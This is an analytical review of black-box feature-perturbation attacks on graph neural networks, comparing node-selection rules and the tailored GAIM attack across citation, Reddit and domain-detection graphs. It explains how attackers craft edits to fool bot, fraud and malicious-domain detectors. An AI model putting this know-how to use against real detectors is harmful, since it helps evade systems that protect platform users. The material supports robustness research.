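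These numbers do not carry over directly to node classification, because in graph classification the attacker uses the true label of each graph to choose the direction, so every molecule is pushed away from its own class. This is how the accuracy of g-U-Nets could fall from 72% to about 17% on NCI1, where guessing between the two classes would give about 50%. Adding a single vector to all nodes could not do this. The changed values are also as unrealistic as those in the citation networks. The features in NCI1 record only each node's atom type, so adding 0.1 to the feature for carbon does not describe a real atom.

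### What a single vector cannot do

In the linear approximation of the 2021 paper, ε shifts the logits of every node it reaches in the same direction, Vε. Suppose that for three classes Vε is (−0.5, 0.2, 1.2). A node of the first class can flip to the second or the third, and a node of the second class can flip only to the third. A node of the third class that the model classifies correctly cannot flip, however large λ is, because ε raises the third logit more than the other two.

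This limits the total damage. If ε pushes towards "bot" so strongly that the model labels every account on the platform a bot, the model is wrong about the 600 genuine accounts but right about all 400 bots, including the 20 it used to miss. A push towards "genuine" could cause at most 400 errors. An attacker who could choose the direction separately for each part of the graph would not have this limit.

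Editing a paper that lies among papers of the favoured class therefore has little effect, and selection rules that use only the graph cannot avoid such papers.

One reviewer of Ma and colleagues' 2020 paper expected more carefully designed changes to make the attack more severe, and another suggested optimising the change with existing methods. An attacker who is not comparing selection rules has less reason to keep the added vector fixed.

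### Tailored changes with a linear surrogate

*GAIM* describes an attack that gives each edited node its own change. The attacker first trains a surrogate on the target graph. The surrogate is an SGC (simplified graph convolution), which is a GCN without activation functions:

H = Â^L X W

Here Â contains the original GCN weights, 1/√(d_i d_j), and W is a single matrix with one row per feature and one column per class. Because the surrogate is linear, the attacker can calculate exactly how a change to one node's features affects the surrogate's logits at another node.

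For a candidate node i and a node j nearby, let ĉ be the class that the surrogate predicts for j, and let c be some other class. The attacker looks for the change ε at node i that maximises the lead of c over ĉ at node j:

p = H_j[c] − H_j[ĉ] + s_ji · Σ_d ε_d (W_dc − W_dĉ)

The number s_ji is the entry of Â^L for nodes j and i. If p is positive, editing i alone is enough to change the surrogate's prediction for j. At most B_f features may change, and every feature must stay between a lower and an upper bound, which are 0 and 1 for a bag of words. In the experiments on citation networks, B_f is 2% of the features.

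Without the limit on the number of features, this is a linear programme, a problem of maximising a linear expression subject to linear constraints. Each feature adds its own term to the sum, so the attacker can solve it without iterative search by moving each feature to its upper bound if W_dc exceeds W_dĉ and to its lower bound otherwise. The limit is not a linear constraint, but the attacker can still find the exact solution by sorting the features by gain and changing only the B_f features with the largest gains.

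### A worked example

Suppose Eva's account has four yes-or-no features, and the surrogate correctly labels her friend Finn as genuine with a margin of 0.5. Eva's features enter Finn's logits with a weight of s = 0.2. The attacker wants to push Finn towards "bot".

| Feature | Eva's value | Weight for "bot" minus weight for "genuine" | Best new value | Gain at Finn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has a photo | 1 | −1.0 | 0 | 0.2 |
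| Posts links every day | 0 | 2.0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Posts at night | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Has a biography | 1 | −1.5 | 0 | 0.3 |

If the attacker may change two features, the best choice is to make Eva post links every day and delete her biography. The gain is 0.7, so p is −0.5 + 0.7 = 0.2, and Finn's label flips to "bot". If the attacker may change only one feature, p is −0.1 and Finn's label stays the same.

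Hugo has Eva's profile but no biography, and he affects a similar friend with the same weight. A uniform vector that adds 1 to the links feature and subtracts 1 from the biography feature would give Hugo a biography value of −1. If the attacker forbids impossible values, only the links feature changes, the gain is 0.4, and the friend's label doesn't flip. The tailored attack deletes Hugo's photo instead, which gives a gain of 0.6 and flips the label.

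If Finn were a bot whom the attacker wanted to pass off as genuine, changing Eva's features would not help, whatever the value of ε, because all four already have the values that most favour "genuine".

### One change for each edited node

A candidate usually has many nodes around it, and the attacker calculates a separate best change for each. An edited node can have only one set of features, so the attacker has to merge these changes. *GAIM* keeps the features and directions that occur most often among them. The paper justifies this with the experimental observation that the separate changes tend to be very similar.

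Much of the similarity follows from the formula for p. The weight s_ji multiplies every feature's gain by the same positive number, so it affects whether node j flips but not which features are best to change. For a given candidate, the best change depends only on the two classes ĉ and c. If Eva has another friend, Gia, with a weight of 0.1 and the same prediction as Finn, all the gains halve but the best two features stay the same. Merging is difficult only when the nodes around a candidate start in different classes or would flip to different ones.

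The attack deals with the second of these cases through a rule called perturbation consistency. For each class c, the attacker counts the nodes that the candidate could flip to c. The candidate's score is the largest of these counts:

S_i = max over c of |M_ic|

M_ic is the set of nearby nodes whose prediction would change to c. Suppose a platform has a third class, "shop", and a candidate could flip five accounts to "bot" and three to "shop". Its score is 5 instead of 8, because a change that mixed bot and shop features might flip none of them.

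The attacker considers only candidates below the degree cap and selects those with the highest scores until the node budget runs out. A node that counts towards one candidate's score does not count towards another's, which prevents overlap much as in GC-RWCS. The method also has a similar limitation, because it tests each candidate alone and so misses nodes whose predictions would change only if the attacker edited two of their neighbours. The score counts changed predictions, so it can also rise when an edit corrects one of the surrogate's errors.

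The same calculation lets an attacker target a class. An attacker who wants the model to misclassify bots counts only nearby nodes that the surrogate labels as bots, while one who wants it to label other nodes as bots counts only nodes that could flip to "bot". A strong uniform vector also pushes every node it reaches towards one class, but in the 2020 formula that class depends on the errors the model makes.

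### Bounds and budgets

The bounds keep a bag of words realistic because every entry remains 0 or 1. They do less to keep other kinds of data realistic. The features of Flickr and Reddit, two larger datasets in *GAIM*, are embeddings without a natural range, so the attacker may move a feature to the largest or smallest value that any feature has in the data. The budget limits the attacker to changing 5% of the features, but only this range limits how far each one moves. *GAIM* suggests that the wide range is why the attack does so much damage on Reddit.

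Raising the feature budget from 1% to 5% on the citation networks, and from 5% to 25% on the two larger graphs, lowered the GCN's accuracy gradually until it levelled off. The sorting step makes this likely, since each additional feature brings a smaller gain than the one before. Increasing the number of edited nodes had a larger effect.

Like the 2021 procedure, this one needs labels to train its surrogate, so it is closer to a grey-box attack than to a no-query black-box one. It also relies on the surrogate and the victim model responding to similar changes. All the victim models in the experiments, including the JK-Nets, had two layers.

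### How much tailoring adds

*GAIM* reports an ablation study, which removes one part of the method at a time. The attack's success rate fell by 7.41% when all edited nodes received the same global change, as in the work of Ma and colleagues. It fell by 4.12% when the attacker ignored perturbation consistency and counted flips to any class.

The effect can be much larger in individual cases. A GCN on Cora had an accuracy of about 86% without an attack, 77.7% after the version with a global change and 67.4% after the full attack, so tailoring more than doubled the loss of accuracy. A JK-Net on Citeseer had an accuracy of 57.4% after the version with a global change, 55.9% after the version without consistency and 51.3% after the full attack.

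The global and tailored attacks differ both in whether all nodes share the same change and in how the attacker finds it, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of sharing. A global change built like those of Ma and colleagues comes from averaged gradients, whereas the tailored changes come from solving for the best change to each node. A fairer test would solve for the best single vector with the same surrogate and bounds, then compare it with the tailored attack to show how much an attacker loses by changing every node in the same way.

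## How much accuracy do these attacks take away?

In the experiments of Ma and colleagues, editing 1% of the nodes lowered a GNN's accuracy by 7 to 34 percentage points with the best selection rules and the looser degree cap. The loss depended mostly on the type of model. *GAIM* later reran the same rules and found that in many cases they did almost no better than choosing nodes at random.

In both the 2020 and 2021 papers, Ma and colleagues changed 2% of the features at 1% of the nodes, measured accuracy on the 20% of nodes held out for testing, and averaged the results over 40 random splits of each citation network. The papers differ mainly in the vector ε, which in 2021 was ten times as large and no longer came from the victim model's gradients.

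### Results on the citation networks

The table gives accuracy (in %) under the 10% cap, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack. "Random" picks nodes under the cap at random, and "Degree" picks the best-connected of those nodes. JK-Net is the version with concatenation.

| Year, model | Dataset | No attack | Random | Degree | RWCS | GC-RWCS | InfMax-Unif | InfMax-Norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
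| 2020, GCN | Cora | 85.6 | 81.3 | 78.2 | 79.5 | 78.5 | – | – |
| 2020, GCN | Citeseer | 75.1 | 71.3 | 67.5 | 69.9 | 65.1 | – | – |
| 2020, GCN | Pubmed | 85.7 | 82.0 | 78.9 | 79.8 | 77.3 | – | – |
| 2020, JK-Net | Cora | 86.2 | 68.8 | 60.7 | 71.2 | 52.7 | – | – |
| 2020, JK-Net | Citeseer | 72.9 | 60.8 | 52.5 | 60.8 | 46.6 | – | – |
| 2020, JK-Net | Pubmed | 85.8 | 75.9 | 63.4 | 70.7 | 62.1 | – | – |
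| 2021, GCN | Cora | 85.5 | 77.6 | 73.4 | 75.7 | 70.0 | 68.8 | 69.1 |
| 2021, GCN | Citeseer | 75.0 | 69.7 | 63.9 | 69.5 | 60.5 | 60.7 | 60.5 |
| 2021, GCN | Pubmed | 85.7 | 79.1 | 73.2 | 78.1 | 70.4 | 69.5 | 67.5 |
| 2021, GAT | Cora | 87.7 | 71.5 | 65.9 | 69.6 | 57.5 | 55.9 | 57.1 |
| 2021, GAT | Citeseer | 74.8 | 70.8 | 65.6 | 70.3 | 62.4 | 62.4 | 62.3 |
| 2021, GAT | Pubmed | 85.2 | 72.8 | 62.2 | 71.5 | 55.4 | 53.7 | 52.5 |

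GC-RWCS caused the largest loss in the table, cutting the JK-Net's accuracy on Cora from 86.2% to 52.7%. Because the attacker edits 1% of the nodes, each percentage point lost corresponds to about one extra error per edited node, provided the test nodes are typical of the graph. Each edited node therefore caused about 34 errors in the JK-Net but only about 7 in the GCN, whose accuracy fell from 85.6% to 78.5%. Errors on the edited nodes themselves can account for at most about one point of any loss, so the rest must be errors on nodes the attacker did not edit.

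On the GCN for Cora, choosing the best-connected nodes (Degree) lowered accuracy slightly more than GC-RWCS did in 2020, to 78.2% against 78.5%. This gap is smaller than the standard errors of 0.4 and 0.5 points. When Ma and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2021 with the 2020 method of building ε, the order reversed, with 78.7% for Degree and 78.3% for GC-RWCS. In the same repeat, GC-RWCS came within two points of its 2020 result for all nine combinations of dataset and model that the two papers share under the 10% cap.

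These accuracies are averages over 40 runs, but an attacker faces only one trained model. Multiplying the standard error by √40 gives the standard deviation between runs. For GC-RWCS in 2020, this is about 3 points for the GCN on Cora and about 12 points for the JK-Net with max-pooling, whose accuracy after the attack averaged 53.3%. One such JK-Net could easily end up at 65% and another at 41%, and an attacker without queries could not tell which one they faced.

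### The vector and the choice of nodes

The attack on random nodes uses the same vector ε as the other attacks but ignores the graph, so it shows roughly how much damage ε does without careful selection of nodes. On the JK-Net for Cora, attacking random nodes lowered accuracy by 17.4 points and GC-RWCS lowered it by 33.5, so the choice of nodes accounts for the other 16.1. Across the 2020 GCNs and JK-Nets and both caps, attacking random nodes did between 34% and 61% as much damage as GC-RWCS. Selection mattered most on Citeseer and least on Cora.

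Choosing nodes by degree is a more demanding baseline, since any attacker who sees the graph can count neighbours. Under the 10% cap, GC-RWCS beat it by 1.3 to 8.0 points in eight of the nine combinations of dataset and model in the main 2020 experiments. For the GCNs, the advantage never exceeded 2.4 points. So an attacker can get much of the benefit of seeing the graph without any theory of random walks, at least against a two-layer GCN.

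The 2021 rules brought a smaller improvement. Ma and colleagues report that both InfMax rules beat all the older ones in 15 of 18 combinations of dataset, model and cap. Under the 10% cap, the better InfMax rule beat GC-RWCS by at most 2.9 points, and by almost nothing on Citeseer. The largest gain was 5.2 points, against the GAT on Pubmed under the 30% cap.

In one of the 2021 paper's strongest results, InfMax-Norm lowered a GCN's accuracy on Pubmed from 85.7% to 67.5%, while GC-RWCS lowered it to 70.4%. With the 2020 vector ε, InfMax-Norm left the same type of model at 76.2%. The change in ε thus accounts for 8.7 of the 18.2 points lost, and switching from GC-RWCS to InfMax-Norm accounts for 2.9, so the difference between the two papers' headline figures comes mostly from ε.

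### The effect of the degree cap

Barring attackers from the best-connected 30% of nodes, instead of 10%, weakens the attacks but doesn't stop them. Under GC-RWCS, the stricter cap raised the accuracy of the GCNs tested in 2020 by 2.2 to 3.0 points and that of the JK-Nets by 2.4 to 9.4 points, with the largest gains on Pubmed. Even under that cap, the accuracy of the JK-Net with concatenation fell to 59.1% on Cora and 49.0% on Citeseer. Protecting the most popular accounts in a social network is therefore only a partial defence, since attackers can do much of the same damage through accounts with few friends.

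RWCS and PageRank performed much worse. Under the 30% cap, attacking nodes chosen by RWCS lowered accuracy less than attacking random nodes in eight of the nine combinations. On the JK-Net for Cora, accuracy was 79.3% after the RWCS attack and 70.7% after the attack on random nodes.

A likely reason is that a tight cap pushes RWCS towards isolated pockets of the graph. Suppose five papers have no links to the rest of Cora and form a star, with one in the middle linked to the other four. With self-loops, the middle paper has degree 5 and the others have degree 2. After four steps, a walker has on average about a 38% chance of being on the middle paper, so the five walkers give it a score of about 1.9. A paper of degree 5 in a large connected part of Cora typically scores about 1, because the average degree there is also about 5. RWCS therefore ranks the middle of the star higher, although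 editing that paper can never flip more than five papers. GC-RWCS avoids this problem because it counts how many targets a node reaches.

### Why JK-Nets and GATs lose more

Ma and colleagues report that JK-Nets and GATs lose more accuracy than GCNs but do not test why. Depth is the obvious possible explanation for the JK-Nets, which have seven layers while the GCN has two.

Depth seems to explain part of why JK-Nets lose more accuracy than GCNs, but not all of it. With seven layers and the 2020 vector, changing the features of random nodes lowered a JK-Net's accuracy by 2.6 to 4.2 times as much as a GCN's, depending on the dataset. In *GAIM*, where the JK-Nets had only two layers, the ratio was 1.4 to 2.3. This comparison is rough because the vectors also differed.

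Depth cannot explain the GATs' results, because they have two layers like the GCNs. Attention is a plausible explanation. If the altered features raise an edited node's attention scores, that node gains weight in its neighbours' outputs and the other nodes lose weight. One could test this conjecture by freezing the attention weights at their pre-attack values and measuring how much less accuracy the GATs lose.

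GCNs sometimes lose more accuracy than GATs. On Citeseer, the strongest attack with the 2021 vector lowered the GCN's accuracy by 14.5 points and the GAT's by 12.5. With a vector from the victim's own gradients, the GAT lost 16.7 points and the GCN 9.4. The 2021 vector came from GCNs, so it may have been less effective against the GAT on this dataset.

### A rerun with different results

*GAIM* compares its own attack, which tailors the change to each edited node, with the older rules. The attack budgets and the shares of training, validation and test nodes are the same as before, but the results are averages over 20 runs. The table gives the accuracy (in %) with the best-connected 10% of nodes excluded. It omits InfMax-Norm, which was always within 1.6 points of InfMax-Unif.

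| Dataset, model | No attack | Random | Degree | PageRank | RWCS | GC-RWCS | InfMax-Unif | GAIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, GCN | 86.3 | 82.6 | 80.0 | 81.9 | 80.7 | 83.1 | 83.5 | 67.6 |
| Cora, JK-Net | 88.0 | 79.5 | 72.3 | 79.1 | 79.9 | 80.0 | 79.9 | 64.6 |
| Cora, GAT | 85.0 | 71.6 | 64.1 | 70.9 | 66.4 | 54.4 | 52.7 | 61.2 |
| Citeseer, GCN | 74.9 | 70.9 | 65.8 | 68.6 | 69.9 | 65.8 | 65.1 | 57.1 |
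| Citeseer, JK-Net | 75.9 | 70.5 | 61.6 | 65.8 | 69.2 | 59.6 | 59.5 | 51.1 |
| Citeseer, GAT | 74.6 | 68.8 | 61.6 | 65.1 | 69.0 | 60.1 | 60.2 | 55.8 |
| Pubmed, GCN | 85.0 | 81.3 | 74.3 | 76.6 | 80.7 | 82.1 | 81.8 | 61.1 |
| Pubmed, JK-Net | 86.1 | 79.1 | 66.1 | 70.5 | 82.3 | 83.8 | 83.9 | 52.4 |
| Pubmed, GAT | 85.1 | 66.1 | 53.7 | 58.7 | 78.8 | 78.9 | 78.5 | 47.8 |

The tailored attack did the most damage in eight of the nine rows. The exception is the GAT on Cora, where InfMax-Unif left 52.7% and the tailored attack 61.2%. Averaged over the three models, the tailored attack cost 22.0 points on Cora, 20.5 on Citeseer and 31.6 on Pubmed. (The text of *GAIM* gives 13.0 points for Pubmed, which does not fit its own table.)

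The older rules did surprisingly badly. On the GCN for Cora, GC-RWCS left accuracy at 83.1% and InfMax-Unif at 83.5%, no better than attacking random nodes, which left it at 82.6%. On Pubmed, both did less damage than random nodes against all three models. GC-RWCS cut the GAT's accuracy on Pubmed to 55.4% in the 2021 experiments, but only to 78.9% here. The older rules clearly beat random nodes, as they had before, only on Citeseer and against the GAT on Cora.

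### What could explain the conflict?

Chance is not a good explanation for the difference, because the standard deviations in *GAIM* are mostly around two points, so an average over 20 runs has a standard error of about half a point. Different depths can explain why the JK-Nets lost less accuracy, but not the results for the GCNs and GATs, which had two layers in both sets of experiments.

The strength of ε may partly explain the results of the rerun in *GAIM*. The rerun follows the 2021 recipe with 20 substitute GCNs, but the paper's main text gives no value for λ and states only that the parameters follow the original papers. Attacking random nodes in the rerun lowered the GCNs' accuracy by 3.7 points on Cora, 4.0 on Citeseer and 3.7 on Pubmed. In the 2021 paper, the losses were 7.9, 5.3 and 6.6 points with λ = 10, but 3.8, 3.4 and 3.7 points with the 2020 vector and λ = 1. The rerun's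 vector therefore seems to have been about as effective against GCNs as the weaker 2020 vector.

When the vector is weak, concentrating the edits works better than spreading them out. This would fit the rerun's result for the GCN on Cora, where RWCS beat GC-RWCS. But with the 2020 vector, Ma and colleagues still found that GC-RWCS beat randomly chosen nodes by 3.4 to 5.3 points on the GCNs, so a weak vector alone does not explain why the advantage vanished.

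RWCS and PageRank are nearly the same score, and in both papers by Ma and colleagues their results never differ by more than 3.4 points on the citation networks. In the rerun on Pubmed, however, PageRank lowered the GAT's accuracy to 58.7%, while RWCS left it at 78.8%, a gap of 20 points. Since both scores rank nodes from the same graph and the attacks use the same vector, the rerun probably computed RWCS differently from the original. A different transition matrix or a mix-up in the order of the nodes could have this effect. GC-RWCS and the InfMax rules use the same powers of the matrix, so the same fault would distort their results too.

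That explanation doesn't work for Cora. Changing the features of the nodes chosen by GC-RWCS lowered the GAT's accuracy by 30.6 points, more than twice the drop from random nodes, but lowered the GCN's by only 3.2. The selection rules use only the graph, so they should pick the same nodes whichever model is under attack. The nodes were evidently well placed, and it remains unclear why the GCN's accuracy fell so little.

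The tailored attack's lead depends on which InfMax results it is compared with. In the rerun, it beat InfMax-Unif on the GCN for Cora by 15.9 points, but its lead over the 68.8% result that Ma and colleagues published in 2021 is only 1.2 points. On Citeseer and Pubmed, it is 3.4 and 6.4 points ahead of the best published InfMax results for the GCN. These comparisons across papers are rough, but they are probably more accurate than the rerun. They also understate one strength of the tailored attack, which kept every word feature at 0 or 1, while the 2021 attack added or subtracted 10.

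### Larger graphs and larger budgets

*GAIM* also covers two larger graphs, Flickr with 89,250 nodes and Reddit with 232,965. The attacker edits 0.1% of the nodes, or about 89 on Flickr and 233 on Reddit, and up to 5% of each node's features. On Reddit, the tailored attack lowered the GCN's accuracy from 94.1% to 73.1%, or roughly 210 additional errors per edited node. PageRank, the best simple rule, lowered it only to 92.4%. Part of this gap may come from the wide range of feature values that the tailored attack can use on Reddit.

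On Reddit, the GAT's accuracy fell from 93.4% to 44.5% when the attacker edited random nodes, and to 16.4% under the tailored attack. Results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of almost 20 points for random nodes. Very large feature values that draw most of the attention weight would produce this pattern, though nobody has checked this. All attacks did much less damage on Flickr. The tailored attack lowered the GCN's accuracy from 51.9% to 44.5%, and choosing nodes by betweenness came within 1.6 points of that.

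*GAIM* does not test the older rules on these two graphs, citing scalability issues. This is a fair objection to GC-RWCS and the InfMax rules, which use the strength of each node's effect on each target. With 232,965 nodes, a full table of these effects would have 54 billion entries. But RWCS needs only the table's column sums, which an attacker can compute for L = 4 by passing over the edges four times. PageRank, which the experiments include, uses the same kind of update.

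The attack does far more damage when it can edit more nodes. The GCN's average accuracy on the three citation networks was 82.1% without an attack, 61.9% when the attacker could edit 1% of the nodes, and 24.5% when the attacker could edit 5%. The last figure is close to the 21.4% that random guessing among the classes would average. The first 1% of nodes therefore lowered accuracy by about 20 points, and each further 1% lowered it by about 9 points on average.

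On Flickr and Reddit too, accuracy falls by less per node as more nodes are edited. The GCN's average accuracy on the two graphs was 73.0% without an attack, 58.8% with 0.1% of the nodes edited and 39.2% with 0.5% edited.

### What a 2026 benchmark adds

The benchmark by Ngo and colleagues compares seven attacks, including Nettack but none of those discussed here, in more than 453,000 training runs on six datasets. Each attack targets one node at a time. The attacker has the training labels and, for most of the attacks, a surrogate model. The main experiments change edges, and an appendix repeats some of them with feature changes. Because of these differences, the error rates are not comparable with the accuracies above, but the findings about method apply to any attack of this kind.

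The way researchers train the victim model can change how much damage they measure. Ngo and colleagues tuned each model on the validation nodes of every split, as someone deploying it would, and compared the results with those from fixed settings. For one combination of attack and model, the error rate differed by 15.27% on average. Tuned models were generally more vulnerable on Cora and Citeseer but sometimes more robust on Pubmed. In 2020, Ma and colleagues closely followed the training settings of the original JK-Net paper. A shift as large as the one Ngo and colleagues found could erase the gap of one to three points between GC-RWCS and the InfMax rules.

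The benchmark also includes a deliberately naive attack that uses only degrees and features to pick which edges to change. On models with defences, it caused the highest error rate in 19 of 45 evasion settings, which is a good reason to take the Degree rule seriously as a baseline. In the *GAIM* rerun, Degree did more damage than RWCS, GC-RWCS and both InfMax rules in five of the nine combinations.

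Ngo and colleagues also criticise the habits of testing a new attack under more favourable conditions than its rivals and of choosing target nodes in a way that leaves out well-connected ones. The first criticism applies to the comparison in *GAIM*, where the new attack tailors its changes while all the others share one vector. The second doesn't apply to untargeted attacks, because their results cover every test node.

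The average over all test nodes can hide large differences. In the benchmark's feature attacks, the success rate was 94.85% for targets with few neighbours and 11.92% for targets with many. This may be because the models average features over neighbours, so one altered neighbour has less effect among many. Most nodes in the citation networks have few neighbours, so these networks are probably easy to attack. The two papers by Ma and colleagues and *GAIM* do not break down errors by the degree of the misclassified node, so they do not show whether well-connected nodes resisted attack as well as those in the benchmark.

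## How realistic is this attacker?

Whether anyone could carry out these attacks depends on how closely the experiments match real systems. The experiments favour the attacker by revealing the whole graph and allowing edits to any node below the degree cap. They are too restrictive in other ways, because a real attacker would usually learn something from the model's predictions and could tailor each change to the node.

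### How many accounts 1% is

The NeurIPS meta-reviewer of the 2020 paper by Ma and colleagues called some of the choices "not very realistic" and gave the ability to change 1% of the nodes as the example. That share is 27 papers on Cora but would be ten million accounts on a platform with a billion. *GAIM* used 0.1% of the nodes on its Reddit graph, or 233 nodes, but the same share of a billion accounts would still be a million.

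Figures on real attackers support the objection for large graphs. *Multi-Instance Adversarial Attack on GNN-Based Malicious Domain Detection* (Nazzal, Khalil and colleagues, 2023) attacks a GNN that separates malicious internet domains from harmless ones. It cites an analysis of phishing data that identified three operators, who owned 19, 106 and 309 domains. The graph in the paper's own experiments has 477,940 domains, so the largest operator's 309 would be less than 0.07% of the graph.

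An attacker who edits a small share of the nodes can still do harm, because the number of errors depends on how many nodes are edited, not on the size of the graph. An attacker with 300 accounts would cause about 2,100 errors at the rate of the 2020 attack on the GCN for Cora (7 per edited node) and about 63,000 at the rate of the tailored attack on Reddit (210 per edited node). On a platform with a billion accounts, even 63,000 errors would lower accuracy by less than 0.01 percentage points, so engineers who monitor only accuracy would miss an attack that made the model wrong about tens of thousands of people.

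These rates are a rough guide at best. People usually have more friends on a social network than papers have citations in Cora, so an edited account would reach more nodes but make up less of each node's average.

A budget of 1% of the nodes is plausible for a small graph, such as a marketplace with 10,000 sellers, where the attacker needs 100 accounts. For a large platform, the number of accounts is a better measure of the attacker's resources than the percentage.

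### Celebrities and other accounts out of reach

The degree cap represents the difficulty of hacking a celebrity's account, but it is far stricter than that reason requires. On a platform with a billion accounts, the 10% cap would exclude roughly 100 million, few of which would belong to celebrities. The attacks also worked under the 30% cap, so their success does not depend on access to the best-connected nodes.

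The assumption that the attacker can get into every other account is more doubtful. Someone who buys stolen passwords gets whichever accounts are for sale, and a bot operator controls only the bots. A selection rule can help only if the attacker holds more accounts than they edit, such as 500 accounts when they edit 27.

The attacks on random nodes give an idea of what such an attacker could achieve. In the 2020 experiments, they did 34% to 61% as much damage as GC-RWCS. An operator's own bots could do less damage than random accounts if they link mainly to one another, because their changes would then reach few other people.

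### Seeing the whole graph

Some graphs are public, such as citations between papers and, on many social platforms, who follows whom. But others are private, such as a bank's record of transfers between customers.

Even with public data, the attacker may not know which graph the defender builds from it. The detector that Nazzal and colleagues attack uses domain name system (DNS) records, which show how domain names translate into IP addresses. The defender links each domain to the IP addresses it points to and the computers that looked it up, and links two domains if they belong to the same parent domain or have similar names. Another defender could use the same records and leave out some of these links, which would change every random-walk score.

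Nazzal and colleagues give their attacker only a partial view of the graph. The attacker knows which domains and IP addresses it owns, estimates the part of the graph around them, and assumes that the defender uses the common types of link. Nazzal and colleagues hypothesize that knowing the rest of the graph would help only a little, because an attacker's domains link mostly to one another. This is more plausible for an attacker who wants to protect those domains than for one who wants to cause errors elsewhere in the graph.

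*Bandits for Structure Perturbation-based Black-box Attacks to Graph Neural Networks* (Wang, Li and Zhou, 2022) also assumes an attacker who can see little of the graph. The attacker knows the neighbours of the account it controls, on the grounds that any user can see their own contacts, and learns the rest by querying the model.

An attacker who edits features might not lose much by seeing only part of the graph. The Degree rule needs only the number of friends each account has, which a platform may display even when it hides their names. In 2020, this rule achieved most of the damage that GC-RWCS did to GCNs, so seeing the whole graph seems to help little against a shallow GCN, but it helps more against a deep model.

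### Learning from the model's answers

The ban on queries is probably the harshest restriction on the attacker. A platform can hide its model's scores, but its actions reveal some of the predictions. A bot operator whose account is removed learns how the platform classified it. In 2021, Ma and colleagues themselves described a real attacker as lacking predictions "for the majority of users", so the attacker could still have predictions for a few.

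Other studies allow the attacker far more access. Nazzal and colleagues' attacker queries the detector about domains until it has enough labels to train a surrogate model, which took 600 queries in their experiments. They note that such services are often free to query through a website or API. *GRAPHTEXTACK* (Ma, Trivedi and Koutra, 2026) likewise assumes that attackers can see a deployed model's predictions but not its internals. Its attack needs the model's confidence in each prediction, which an attacker can't learn from having an account banned.

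Hiding the model could also hurt the attacker more than the experiments suggest. Bahi observes that organisations seldom deploy the architectures at the top of public leaderboards, so a surrogate may differ from the real model in architecture as well as weights. In *Navigating the Black Box*, Lyu, Li and colleagues (2025) found that two surrogate-based attacks were much less successful when the surrogate and target model were trained on different data. The 20 substitute GCNs that Ma and colleagues used in 2021 favoured the attacker because they were trained on the same graph as the target model.

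The surrogate in the domain study was also trained on different data, and it treated all links alike, while the detector distinguishes between types of link. The attack still worked, probably because the surrogate's training labels came from the detector itself, so it learned to imitate the detector's decisions. An attacker who makes no queries cannot train a surrogate this way.

### Which features an attacker can change

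In Ma and colleagues' recommender example, the attacker edits the profiles of hacked users. Tao, Cao and colleagues (2021) consider such edits hard to carry out in *Single Node Injection Attack against Graph Neural Networks*. They argue that changing an existing node "requires high authority" because outsiders cannot access the database that holds the graph.

This attacker is least realistic when the attack changes features that only the platform can write. A bot operator can edit a bot's profile without any special authority, and someone with a stolen password can edit another person's profile. Neither can change the account creation date recorded by the platform.

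In the domain study, Nazzal and colleagues make the same distinction for each feature. They treat five of the detector's 21 domain features as editable: the length of the name and whether it contains digits, a "www" prefix, a one-character part or a certain kind of repetition. The attacker can't change other features. For example, only an accredited institution can get a name ending in ".edu".

Ma and colleagues choose the features with the largest effect on the loss without considering whether an attacker could change them. If an attacker could edit only five of 21 features, many of the most damaging ones would be unavailable.

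In *The Confidence Trap*, Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that an attacker targeting a bank's fraud detector could add edges by making fake transactions, but would find it harder to change a feature such as a user's age. They use this argument briefly to justify studying edge attacks, and do not measure how hard either change is. Which attack is easier depends on who supplies the data and who checks it. On a social platform, features could be easier to change than edges, because users type in their own age but a friendship needs the other person's consent.

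Changing a node's features can also change its edges. The domain detector links domains with similar names, so renaming a domain can change both its features and its links. The 2020 formulation of the problem keeps all edges fixed, which would be wrong for such a graph.

Citation networks, the main test data for these attacks, are a poor fit for feature edits because published papers are hard to change. Writing a new paper is easier, and Ma, Trivedi and Koutra mention fraudulent publications as a realistic way to add nodes to such a graph.

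### When the features are text

In many graphs, called text-attributed graphs, the raw data at each node is text, such as a profile, a product description or an abstract. Newer systems use a language model to turn this text into an embedding, which the GNN uses as the node's features.

When a language model computes the features from text, the attacker can edit the text but can't set the feature values directly. In a bag of words, adding a new word to any paper raises the same entry by the same amount. A language model's embedding depends on context, so adding the same sentence to two profiles generally shifts their embeddings by different vectors. The attacker therefore can't simply add a fixed ε to every node's features or double its strength λ.

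Lyu and colleagues consider it unrealistic to let an attacker set embeddings directly. Their experiments show how much less effective an attack can become when the attacker has to write real text. They use two graphs of Amazon products, one of history books and one of fitness items, in which an edge joins products that customers often buy or view together. For each target, the attacker adds five new products with one link each. The table shows the percentage of targets that a two-layer GCN misclassified after the attack, having classified all of them correctly before.

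| Attack | Content of the new nodes | History books | Fitness items |
|---|---|---|---|
| TDGIA | Embeddings set directly | 40.4 | 39.0 |
| WTGIA | Text that a language model builds from chosen words | 16.6 | 8.5 |
| RandLLM | Random text on the right topic | 25.6 | 32.9 |
| ATAG-LLM | Text on the right topic but unlike the target's | 25.1 | 73.2 |

The version of WTGIA in this test builds on TDGIA, so comparing the first two rows comes closest to isolating the effect of text. Requiring the attack to write real text reduced its success by more than half on books and by more than three quarters on fitness items.

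Real text can still be effective. Lyu and colleagues' method, ATAG-LLM, did better on fitness items than the attack that sets embeddings directly. On books, it did no better than random text. This helps an attacker who cannot query the model, because random text on the right topic requires no knowledge of the model.

Attacks that alter existing text look weaker. Ma, Trivedi and Koutra tested three methods from research on language models, which aim to change words or characters as little as possible, and applied them to every node before training. The best of the three lowered accuracy from 81.0% to 74.4% on Cora and from 83.5% to 75.5% on a graph of Amazon products. It had no effect on Pubmed. An attacker who rewrites a whole profile has more freedom and could probably do more damage than these results show.

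### One change for every account

The uniform perturbation assumes an attacker who knows nothing about the individual accounts, but anyone who can edit a profile can normally read it first. An attacker could easily tailor 27 profiles by hand, and a language model could do much of the tailoring for a larger number. ATAG-LLM already writes separate text for each target.

The gains from tailoring in *GAIM* suggest that making a uniform change weakens the attack unnecessarily. A uniform change may also be easier to notice, because many accounts would change in the same way at the same time.

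### What the attacker wants

In an untargeted attack, every error counts equally. That suits someone who wants to discredit a system, but most criminals have narrower aims. Nazzal and colleagues argue that attacks on a detector's overall performance are easy to notice and don't help an attacker who needs their own domains to pass as harmless.

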